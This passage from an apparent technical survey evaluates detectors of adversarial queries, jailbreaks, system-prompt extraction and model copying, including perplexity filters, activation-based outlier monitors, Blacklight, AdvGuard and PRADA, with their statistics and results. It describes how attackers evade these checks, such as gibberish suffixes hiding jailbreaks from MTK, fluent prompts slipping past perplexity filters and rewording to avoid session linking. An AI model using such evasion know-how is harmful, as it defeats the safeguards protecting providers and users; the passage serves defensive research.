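The best of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer changed, rather than measuring distance. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. Attackers who knew about it succeeded 98% of the time, with changes about five times as large but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had found an intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from natural ones. They recommended that researchers test against informed attackers and report detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

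### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Breaking ten detectors does not show that another will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt new detectors.

In his proof, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to label an input. It is robust on a natural picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either refuses or still gives the correct label. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an altered picture x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x, as follows:

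1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does label, and output that label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the output is correct. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

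This makes claims about detectors easier to judge. If a detector is right 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, then some classifier can be right 90% of the time for changes up to 4/255. The best known classifier reached about 79% without extra training data. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers reported such a breakthrough.

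The proof assumes that the distance obeys the triangle inequality, which step 2 depends on, and that robustness means withstanding every possible alteration within the limit. It also ignores how much computation the classifier needs. For a neural network, the search in step 2 is generally intractable, so nobody could run the resulting classifier in practice.

Tramèr argues that even an impractical classifier would be a breakthrough, because nobody knows how to get this much robustness even with unlimited computing. The evidence suggests that training data are the bottleneck, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. I don't think the logic of the proof depends on how much computation the search takes, but his argument that the classifier would be a breakthrough rests on current knowledge and could become outdated.

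The result shows that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification, not that it is impossible. It concerns small changes to an input that has a correct label, so it does not cover extraction queries, which have no original to stay close to, or jailbreaks that are entirely new text. In the proof, the detector is a function of one input, so the result does not apply to a stateful detector that flags thousands of near-duplicates. A detector that fails against the worst possible alteration may still catch many of the attacks that people actually send.

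### Perplexity and readable attacks

For text, there is a score that needs no embedding. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the light of the tokens before it. For a query of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the perplexity is

PPL = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)]

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. An outlying query is one whose wording the model predicts poorly.

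Some jailbreaks end in a string of tokens that an automated search has found to make the target model comply. The search picks tokens for their effect on the model rather than their meaning, so the string usually reads as gibberish and has very high perplexity. Role-plays and persuasive appeals, by contrast, consist of normal sentences. Attackers often generate them with a language model, which favours probable tokens, so their perplexity is low. A perplexity filter measures how unusual the wording is, so it can miss a harmful request written in plain English.

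Averaging perplexity over a whole query can hide even gibberish. If the first 90 tokens of a query have a perplexity of 10 and the last 10 have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole query is only about 20. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the query separately. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, saw this dilution in conversations where only a few tokens were anomalous.

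Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a windowed-perplexity filter on twelve families of published jailbreaks. One family, SAA, wraps a request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter caught every SAA prompt in the tests for three of four language models, and 25% of them for the fourth. Its average detection rate over all twelve families was only 9% to 17%.

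Ordinary users also write things that are hard to predict, such as misspelt questions or pasted error messages. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the filter's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a tidy collection of instructions, it flagged 12% to 17% of harmless prompts from real users.

### Outlier detectors for jailbreaks

Recent detectors mostly apply the older scores to sentence embeddings or to a language model's activations. These represent meaning as well as wording, so the detectors have some chance of catching fluent attacks.

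T3, a detector by Ganguly and colleagues, learns from about 40,000 prompts, all of them safe. Three encoders embed each prompt, and for each encoder T3 computes four features from nearest neighbours, such as whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any safe one. A model fitted to the features of safe prompts then gives the anomaly score. Two of the four features also depend on the other prompts under test, so the same query can score differently when tested alongside different prompts.

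On six sets of harmful prompts, T3 had to flag between 16% and 88% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones, depending on the set and the version of T3. The lowest of these rates was on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests. T3 did much better on HILL, a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, where it flagged 4.4% of safe prompts at the same detection rate. This is encouraging because HILL is designed to look innocent.

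The reported results across 14 or more languages are less convincing. The safe test prompts came from T3's own held-out collection, and T3's training text was English, so a detector could score well by flagging Japanese prompts, for example, only because of their language.

Feng and colleagues show that this worry is realistic. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data without jailbreaks, and then added outlier scores to its output. The Mahalanobis distance used the guard model's activations. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations, the share of jailbreaks caught rose as follows:

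| Monitor | Unseen jailbreaks caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 97.8% |

The Swahili conversations were translations of safe ones. Adding 20 of them to the data for the Mahalanobis score cut its false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering the average detection rate across the benchmark's seven kinds of failure. So a provider can fix such a problem with a few examples once it knows about it, but the 1% rate does not cover kinds of benign traffic that the provider has not yet seen. The monitors use the model's replies as well as the prompts, so they have more information than a filter that must act before the model answers.

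*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) first tested plain outlier scores on a model that reads both images and text. Mahalanobis distance from benign activations was nearly perfect on an existing test. The paper still moved on to a score that requires recorded attacks, because it compares a prompt's distance from benign examples with its distance from malicious ones.

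The most detailed independent test concerns MTK, a detector introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). MTK stores 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer of the language model, it records how the stored malicious prompts rank among the new prompt's nearest benign neighbours. An isolation forest then scores the resulting sequence of ranks. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

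Tehabsim and colleagues first set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on curated instructions. On real users' prompts, the actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. They then set the threshold on real users' prompts, which brought false alarms to between 3% and 6% for both MTK and windowed perplexity. The detection rates were:

| Language model | MTK, SAA | MTK, mean of 12 families | Perplexity, SAA | Perplexity, mean of 12 families |
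|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 57.0% | 100% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 74.2% | 100% | 23.3% |
| Mistral | 100% | 60.8% | 100% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 55.4% | 25.2% | 12.1% |

At a nominal 1%, MTK's mean detection rate fell to between 12% and 37%.

The detection rate for Llama-3 was only 0.2%, even though the AUROC for the same attack was 0.918. Nearly all SAA prompts scored higher than most benign prompts, but almost none passed the threshold, which only the top 5% of benign prompts exceeded. The suffix was responsible, since in a larger set of SAA prompts for Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% with the suffix and 96.9% without it. A perplexity filter can detect the attack by the gibberish that hid it from MTK, which is a good argument for running both detectors.

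Detection also depended on which prompts were stored. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the stored malicious prompts with prompts shaped like SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the mean for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change worsened detection of both SAA and the other families.

All of these jailbreaks were already published and were sent without any attempt to avoid MTK. The paper that introduced MTK reports that earlier detectors easily fail against an adaptive attacker because they inspect only a fixed part of the model, and the attacker can shift the signs of an attack into layers they don't monitor.

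## Queries that are too similar to earlier queries

The detectors in the previous section flag queries that lie far from ordinary ones. When an attacker searches for an adversarial example, each picture may look like any other photograph of a dog, but it lies much closer to the attacker's earlier pictures than two ordinary uploads would to each other. A detector can therefore measure the distance from each new query to stored ones and raise an alarm when that distance is too small. Researchers call such a detector stateful because it keeps earlier queries.

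### Why the search produces near-duplicates

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular dog photograph "cat". The attacker would benefit most from knowing the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the picture raise the classifier's confidence in "cat" fastest. Without the model's weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by altering the picture and measuring how much the confidence changes. Each alteration must be small because the slope varies from place to place. For example, the curve y = x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1. A step of 0.01 gives an estimate of 2.01, but a step of 1 gives 3. A picture consists of thousands of numbers, so a good estimate takes many queries, all close to the same picture.

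If the service returns only labels, most small changes to a picture don't change the label. So the NES attack, named after the natural evolution strategies it uses to estimate gradients, sends a cluster of pictures around each point and treats the share labeled "cat" as the confidence. Each measurement therefore requires many near-duplicate queries.

The Boundary attack needs no gradient. It starts from a real picture of a cat and gradually changes it to look more like a photograph of a dog, staying close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. After each step, it queries the classifier to check that the answer is still "cat". Longer steps would produce fewer similar queries, but when Chen and colleagues tried steps long enough to avoid detection, the attack no longer converged.

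This applies only to attackers who want a particular picture misclassified. The classifier that Chen and colleagues used was right about 92% of the time, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could expect to find one after submitting about 13 unrelated photographs.

### A detector built on the fifty nearest pictures

Chen and colleagues' detector handles each new picture in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the picture into 256 numbers.
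2. The detector finds the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm.
4. After an alarm, it clears the history, and the provider closes the account.

The encoder's training adds up the two penalties described earlier. If a similar pair has embeddings e₁ and e₂, and a different pair has e₃ and e₄, the total penalty is

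L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

with m² = 10. Researchers call this a contrastive loss. If the similar pair is 0.5 apart and the different pair is 2 apart, the penalty is 0.25 + (10 − 4) = 6.25, and most of it comes from the different pictures being too close. Chen and colleagues made the similar pairs by altering training images in ways that keep the content recognisable, such as rotating them or changing the brightness.

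Choosing the number of neighbours, k, involves a trade-off. The detector can't raise an alarm until it has stored k pictures, so it catches an attack sooner when k is small. With a larger k, ordinary pictures have a higher average distance, so the provider can set a higher threshold without extra false alarms. An attacker has to spread the queries out more to stay above that threshold. Chen and colleagues found that this gain levelled off at around k = 50.

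Their limit of 0.1% false alarms means that the threshold flags 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

Storing the embeddings of an account's queries is cheap. At 1,800 pictures a minute, the maximum rate Google's image service then allowed, an account would send 10.8 million in 100 hours. Their embeddings, each made of 256 two-byte numbers, would take up about 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen and colleagues priced at no more than 14 cents a month.

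### One alarm for every 51 queries

Chen and colleagues ran the NES and Boundary attacks in their usual form and in versions adapted to evade their own detector. The table gives averages per successful attack, and the last column was calculated by division.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms | Queries per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
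| NES, simple disguise | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Attack using a stand-in model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The detector raised as many alarms as it could against the two unmodified attacks. It must store 50 pictures before it can check the next one, and an alarm empties the store, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) state this limit in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* as D ≤ Q/(k + 1), where D is the number of alarms, Q is the number of queries, and k is the number of stored pictures, here 50. They used the same detector against attackers who repurpose someone else's classifier, for example by making a model trained on everyday objects sort medical images.

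Because the number of queries limits the number of alarms, fewer alarms do not always mean weaker detection. The simple disguise cut the alarms for NES from 6,377 to 264, but only because the adapted attack needed fewer queries. The detector still raised as many alarms as the limit allowed. The learned disguise did weaken detection, since the detector raised only 97 alarms over 13,400 queries, or 37% of the roughly 263 possible.

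The encoder improved detection of the stronger disguises. Against the learned disguise, the detector raised 97 alarms with the encoder but only 12 when it compared raw pixels. The two versions did equally well against the simple disguise in the table.

Both unmodified attacks still succeeded every time, because an alarm by itself does not change the classifier's answers. The protection comes from closing accounts. If each alarm closes one account, the Boundary attacker needs 288 accounts to produce a single adversarial example, which is a serious obstacle if each account requires a new credit card but a small one if accounts are free. Chen and colleagues also calculated how long an attack would take from one account without triggering an alarm. With a query history of 100 hours, an attacker who would otherwise cause 97 alarms would have to wait 9,700 hours, more than a year.

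The false-alarm rate is the weakest part of the evidence because it was measured on CIFAR-10 images in random order, which are mostly pictures of unrelated things. Real users upload ten shots of the same dog, crop a picture and try again, or connect a security camera that sends nearly the same view every second. The test left out this kind of benign traffic, which is the most likely to trigger the detector.

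### Fingerprints and similar pairs

Blacklight, which compares queries across all accounts, uses hashes instead of an encoder. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes how it processes a picture. It first rounds pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide, so that 120 and 123 count as the same. It then slides a window along the picture, 20 values at a time for small images, and uses a one-way hash function to turn the contents of each window into a short code. Identical contents always give the same code, but nobody can work back from the code to the contents. Blacklight keeps 50 of the codes as the picture's fingerprint and flags a new picture if its fingerprint shares enough codes with any stored one.

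A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contains 3,072 values, so it has 3,053 windows of 20 values. If one value moves into another bin, at most 20 windows change, and over 99% of the codes stay the same. Looking up codes in a table is also fast, and *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average search time does not grow with the number of stored queries.

The Blacklight paper reports that its detector caught most attacks within two to six queries and the Boundary attack within 40. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except Boundary, while the detector of Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2%. By design, that older detector can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, or 1.96%. The difference matters if accounts are free and the provider can only refuse the queries it flags. Under those conditions, no attack succeeded against Blacklight,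 while 78% to 100% succeeded against the older detector.

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later found Blacklight less reliable against some attacks. On three collections of colour photographs, Blacklight flagged between 1% and 21% of the Boundary attack's queries.

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, uses its count of similar pairs to detect model extraction. Some methods of copying an image classifier start from a few real pictures and keep sending slightly altered versions, so pairs accumulate in the account. Hooda and colleagues report that SEAT can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. (PRADA, an older detector of model extraction, tests whether the distances between queries follow a bell curve.)

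### The cost of a higher threshold

All these detectors have a threshold for how similar is too similar. Hooda and colleagues studied how it ties the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. In their model, a detector computes features H(x) for a query x and flags the query if they lie within τ of the features of a stored one. For two unrelated natural images x₁ and x₂, the false-alarm rate is

α = Pr[‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ]

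and for an attacker who adds random noise δ to a picture x, the detection rate is

Pr[‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ].

Raising τ never lowers either rate. To get a limit on detection, Hooda and colleagues also assume that the noise in each of the image's d values follows a normal distribution with standard deviation β, and that the distance between the features of two images is between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images themselves.

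Two steps then give the limit. A detected query must have noise no longer than τ/K_L, because longer noise would push the features more than τ apart. Meanwhile, all natural pairs closer than τ/K_U cause false alarms, so at least a share 1 − α of pairs must lie further apart than that. If the average distance between natural images is M, this is possible only if τ is at most K_U × M/(1 − α). Together,

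detection rate ≤ Pr[‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α)].

The formula allows less detection when the noise is larger or when natural images lie closer together, but it restricts the detector only if the noise is about as long as the distance between two unrelated photographs. Suppose that distance averages 15 for images with 3,072 values. Noise with β = 0.01 has a typical length of 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, so the formula allows a detection rate of practically 100%. The limit would start to matter at a β of about 0.27, which is more than a quarter of the brightness range, so the attacker's changes would hardly be small.

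The assumption about distances is also strong. A continuous encoder that compresses 3,072 numbers into 256 must give some different images the same embedding. K_L is then zero, and the limit disappears. Hooda and colleagues note that the features are not continuous in Blacklight or in PIHA, a similar detector that hashes a blurred version of the image.

Their measurements are therefore better evidence of the trade-off than the theorem is. They computed false alarms on up to a million images and found that, for both detectors, catching more noisy copies always meant flagging more natural images. Larger noise worsened the trade-off, and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, both detectors did badly once β exceeded 0.01. Larger noise also hurts the attacker, because it makes estimates of the gradient less accurate.

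In the formula, α applies to a single pair of images, but a detector like Blacklight compares each query with everything in its store. If unrelated images matched once in a million pairs and the store held a million images, about 63% of new images would match at least one of them, assuming independent matches. A service-wide detector therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate per pair.

### Attackers who know the detector

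Blacklight looked nearly perfect against unmodified attacks. Li, Shan and colleagues also tested it against several adaptive attackers, including an idealised one who could estimate gradients without error, and it detected 81% to 100% of those attacks.

In 2023, researchers including Hooda published OARS, an adaptive attack that works with many existing search methods. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six search methods against Blacklight and PIHA on up to four image collections. None of the unmodified methods succeeded against either detector. With OARS, the average success rate was 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA.

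Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, reported lower success rates for OARS against Blacklight than Li, Zhang and colleagues had. In their tests, OARS never succeeded on CIFAR-10 and succeeded 35% or 55% of the time on ImageNet, depending on the search. Li, Zhang and colleagues had reported 82% and 98% for the same two searches on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues stopped each attack after 50,000 queries instead of 100,000 and used 20 images instead of 100, which may explain part of the gap. Both sets of results show that Blacklight doesn't stop every attack. Lee and colleagues also evaded it with a simpler attack of their own.

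They trace the weakness to the quick approximation that detectors use because checking whether two pictures are essentially the same is slow. The approximation treats some pairs as different even though they are essentially the same. The OARS results also indicate that when a detector refuses queries one at a time, each refusal reveals information about its threshold. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested keeping the encoder secret and closing accounts only after a delay.

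A lower similarity threshold would catch more of the disguised queries but also flag more ordinary users. Defenders have therefore looked for additional evidence to distinguish attacks from harmless repetition.

### Judging a whole cluster of queries

Query Provenance Analysis examines how the queries in a group relate to each other. It represents each query as a node in a graph and links it to the most similar earlier query if their similarity exceeds what is usual for benign images. The strength of the link is the share of hash codes the two queries have in common. An attacker searching for an adversarial example samples around one image, moves a step and samples again, so the attack queries form a large tree, while unrelated queries mostly stay unlinked.

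The anomaly score of a cluster is the sum of its link strengths, because an average would be misleading. In a hypothetical example, an attacker who keeps the queries fairly dissimilar might produce 40 of them, joined by 39 links of strength 0.4, while three nearly identical holiday photographs have two links of strength 0.9. The photographs would look more suspicious on average (0.9 against 0.4), but the sum is 15.6 for the attack and 1.8 for the photographs.

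To decide whether the highest score is too high, the detector uses Grubbs' test, a standard test for a single outlier:

G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation

The detector flags the cluster if G exceeds a critical value that depends on the number of clusters. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) With 20 clusters and a significance level of 1%, the critical value is 2.88. If 19 clusters score 1 and the last one scores 15.6, G is 4.25, so the detector flags the last one. It then removes that cluster and repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

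Grubbs' test assumes that ordinary scores follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when most benign clusters are tiny and a few are larger. A second stage therefore uses a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of links, to examine the shape of each flagged cluster. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed this stage in a test with one of the attacks, the average false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 5.3%.

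The complete detector cut the average success rate of OARS from roughly 80% to 4.1%. It also raised far fewer false alarms on harmless but repetitive queries, flagging 0.23% of frames from 100 randomly chosen YouTube videos of faces, compared with 31.7% for Blacklight and 23.7% for PIHA. The high rates for Blacklight and PIHA are further evidence that testing a detector on shuffled photographs is a poor way to predict how it will treat real users.

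The detector can miss attacks that use few queries, though. It ignores clusters of 15 queries or fewer, and it raised its first alarm after about 20 queries on average, four times as many as Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, two of the searches still succeeded 18% and 20% of the time with OARS, because they needed no more than ten queries for some pictures. As searches become more efficient, more attacks may finish before the tree is large enough for the detector to recognise.

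The graph network also learned from labelled examples of the same six searches that Li, Zhang and colleagues used in the tests, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle a new kind of search. OARS was designed to beat detectors that look for one close match, so the low success rate is encouraging but doesn't show what would happen if an attacker tried to defeat this detector specifically.

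### Changes in the model's answers

A security camera and an attacker both send long runs of similar pictures, but the attacker chooses each picture based on earlier answers. Lee and colleagues use this difference as a second signal. Their detector first collects sequences of similar queries, using a secret random element to make the comparison harder to probe. It then tracks the classifier's confidence in one label over time. During an attack on a dog photograph, the confidence in "dog" might fall from 0.97 to 0.92, 0.85 and 0.76, while for a camera pointing at a sleeping dog it might vary between 0.94 and 0.97. The provider can run this check even if it returns only labels, since the model computes the confidence scores anyway.

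The Ljung–Box test measures whether values in a sequence are related to the values before them. For n scores, it computes

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_h²/(n − h)]

where r₁ is the correlation between neighbouring scores, r₂ the correlation between scores two places apart, and so on up to h places. Unrelated scores rarely give a large Q. With 15 scores and only neighbours considered, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives Q = 0.7, which chance would exceed about 39% of the time. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm when the probability is below 2.5%.

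They compared their detector with Blacklight on four kinds of 50-query sequence. The table shows how many sequences out of 100 each detector flagged in the ImageNet tests. "Tuned" means Lee and colleagues adjusted Blacklight's settings for the best overall accuracy.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
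| One picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera images | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms but also more than half of its detections, the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues describe. The second signal avoided this trade-off, at least in this test. When Lee and colleagues hid attacks in a longer stream of mixed traffic, up to 9% of the queries their detector flagged were benign. They call this a false-positive rate, although that term usually means the share of benign queries that are flagged.

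The method relies on benign scores being unrelated over time, which won't hold for every camera. As the light fades in the evening, a classifier's confidence may drop steadily without an attacker. The camera images in these tests came from only a few feeds, so the tests could easily have missed false alarms of this kind.

Lee and colleagues also tried OARS against the first stage of their detector, with two kinds of search. OARS failed on all 20 images in each test. With so few images, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

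### Follow-up questions that look like probing

Harmless repetition is much more common with language models, because a normal conversation consists of related questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter may next ask for a shorter version, then a friendlier one. An attacker trying to extract the system prompt also rewords one request repeatedly.

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues built to detect this kind of attack, is designed much like Query Provenance Analysis. A text classifier first checks each query on its own and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then links the remaining queries in a session by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, adds up the links in each cluster, applies Grubbs' test, and passes outliers to a graph neural network. If the network detects an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

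Nayan and colleagues measure how similar each of 10,000 benign queries is to its second most similar neighbour, and set the threshold for a link at the 80th percentile of these similarities. A fifth of the benign queries therefore have at least two neighbours close enough to link, so links between such queries are common.

The structure of a cluster helps to sort them out. Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and added the stages one by one:

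| Stages in use | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier only | 69% | 18.3% |
| With Grubbs' test | 100% | 6.7% |
| With graph network as well | 100% | 3.2% |

Across three collections of conversations, the full detector caught every attack query and flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of benign ones. Even 1.3% is high for a system that ends the session when it flags a query.

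Nayan and colleagues also placed AdvGuard between a model and two automated attackers that revise their queries after each answer or refusal. The attackers recovered the exact system prompt 73% to 95% of the time without a defence, depending on the attack and the model, and at most 1% of the time with AdvGuard. However, Nayan and colleagues did not design these attackers to avoid AdvGuard. They acknowledge that someone who varied the wording enough might leave few links between queries, and they exclude attackers who coordinate several accounts.

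The tests on conversations also differ from real use. Nayan and colleagues shuffled the queries into one stream, whereas AdvGuard is meant to follow a single user's session. AdvGuard analyses a cluster's structure only once the cluster contains 30 queries, but conversations in WildChat average about 12 turns. In most real sessions of that length, AdvGuard would never use the graph, and the text classifier alone would have to catch the attack.

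## Testing whether the distances between queries follow a bell curve

An attacker can copy an image classifier by querying it with altered versions of a few real pictures. The attacker chooses how much to alter each picture, which affects the distances between queries. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed detecting model extraction from these distances. They expected the distances between an ordinary user's queries to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and those in an attack to depart from it. A standard test of normality can then serve as the detector.

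PRADA checks the distances between one account's queries against a bell curve, instead of comparing the queries with a reference set of other people's benign queries. It should therefore work for any input with a sensible measure of distance. The provider needs benign traffic only to choose the alarm threshold. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes PRADA as comparing queries with benign ones using maximum mean discrepancy, but the algorithm in the original paper does not do this.

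### How PRADA processes a query

For each account, PRADA keeps a list D of distances and, for every label, a collection of stored pictures called a growing set. It handles a new picture as follows:

1. The classifier labels the picture, for example "stop sign".
2. PRADA measures the distance from the picture to each member of the growing set for that label, and adds the smallest of these distances to D. The first picture with a given label has no neighbours, so it just starts the set.
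3. If the smallest distance is above a limit T, the picture joins the growing set. T is the mean of the smallest distances recorded for the set's members, minus their standard deviation, and it never goes down.
4. Once D contains more than 100 distances, PRADA leaves out any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest.
5. If W is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

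Suppose the growing set for stop signs has three members with recorded distances of 0 (for the first picture), 8 and 7. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 3.6, so T is about 1.4. If a new picture is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, which is below T, PRADA adds 0.5 to D but does not add the picture to the set. This saves storage while still including the distances of near-duplicates in the test. In one simulation, a client sent 6,000 pictures of digits and PRADA stored 3,374 of them.

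An attack produces repeated distances because it alters images by regular amounts. If the attacker changes each of the 784 pixels in a digit image by 0.1, the altered version is always 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its original. When Juuti and colleagues plotted the distances in D, those from benign queries roughly formed a bell curve, while those from attacks formed tall spikes at a few values.

### The Shapiro–Wilk statistic

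For n distances sorted from smallest to largest, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎, with mean x̄, the statistic is

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + a₂x₍₂₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²]

The weights a₁ to aₙ describe how a sorted normal sample should be spaced. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), which uses the same test to look for flaws in random numbers, gives them as

a = mᵀV⁻¹ / ‖V⁻¹m‖

Here m lists the average smallest value, the average second-smallest value and so on across samples from a standard normal distribution, and V is the covariance matrix of those sorted values. For samples of five values, m is (−1.16, −0.50, 0, 0.50, 1.16) and the weights are (−0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241, 0.665).

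W equals the squared correlation between the sorted data and these weights. It is close to 1 when the data have the spacing of a normal sample, and lower when they bunch together or have a long tail on one side. Take two sets of five distances:

- 3, 4, 5, 6, 7: the weighted sum is 0.665 × (7 − 3) + 0.241 × (6 − 4) = 3.14, the squared deviations add up to 10, and W = 3.14²/10 = 0.99.
- 3, 3, 3, 3, 7: the weighted sum is 0.665 × (7 − 3) = 2.66, the squared deviations add up to 12.8, and W = 0.55.

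The second set might come from four alterations of equal size and one unrelated picture. Five values are far too few to judge reliably, so PRADA waits until it has more than 100.

Juuti and colleagues also tried two other normality tests. The Anderson–Darling test compares the share of the data below each value with the share that a normal distribution would put there. With the data standardised and sorted as z₁ to zₙ, and Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution below z, it computes

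A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(zₙ₊₁₋ᵢ))]

The logarithms give extra weight to the two tails, and a large A² indicates a poor fit. The K-squared test uses only two features of the data, skewness (how lopsided they are) and kurtosis (how heavy their tails are). It converts each into a standard score and adds the squares:

K² = Z(skewness)² + Z(kurtosis)²

The K² test can miss the kind of spikes that attacks produce. Suppose two thirds of the distances are 10, a sixth are 8.27 and a sixth are 11.73. The skewness is 0 and the kurtosis is 3, as in a normal distribution, so K² stays near zero even though D contains only three different values. In a large sample, W would be about 0.75.

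Juuti and colleagues chose the Shapiro–Wilk test because its statistic, W, differed most between their benign and attack queries. They also cite an earlier comparison that found it the most powerful test of normality.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

They tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one for German traffic signs. The Tramèr attack starts with 5,000 random inputs and then searches along lines between earlier ones. The Papernot attack starts with real pictures and alters them repeatedly, using the copied model to choose the direction. Juuti and colleagues' own attack, T-RND, is similar but pushes each picture towards a randomly chosen category. The last three columns give the number of queries before the alarm:

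| Classifier and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Digits, δ = 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | 500 |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | 540 |

PRADA raises an alarm when an attack switches from its first kind of query to its second. On the digits, the Papernot attack started with 100 real pictures, and PRADA detected it 20 queries later. PRADA needs thousands of queries to detect the Tramèr attack because that attack starts with a long series of random inputs, and the distances between them are close to a bell curve.

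By then, T-RND had already used its 100 real digits to build a copy that scored 82.9% for agreement with the original, compared with 97.9% after 102,400 queries. An early alarm therefore did little to protect the digit classifier from copying, but it was more useful against an attacker who wanted the copy to prepare adversarial examples. The share of such examples that made the original give a chosen wrong answer rose from 6.5% at the start to 39.3% at the end.

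The false-alarm rates come from simulated clients who each sent 6,000 pictures. Juuti and colleagues divided each client's stream into 120 chunks of 50 queries and counted a chunk as a false alarm if PRADA raised any alarm in it. Some clients sent digits or signs from another collection, and some sent random pixels. Using varied sources is a better test than shuffling a single dataset, but each source had only five clients. The 15 clients on the digit classifier triggered no false alarms, but the true share of clients who would trigger one could still be as high as 18%.

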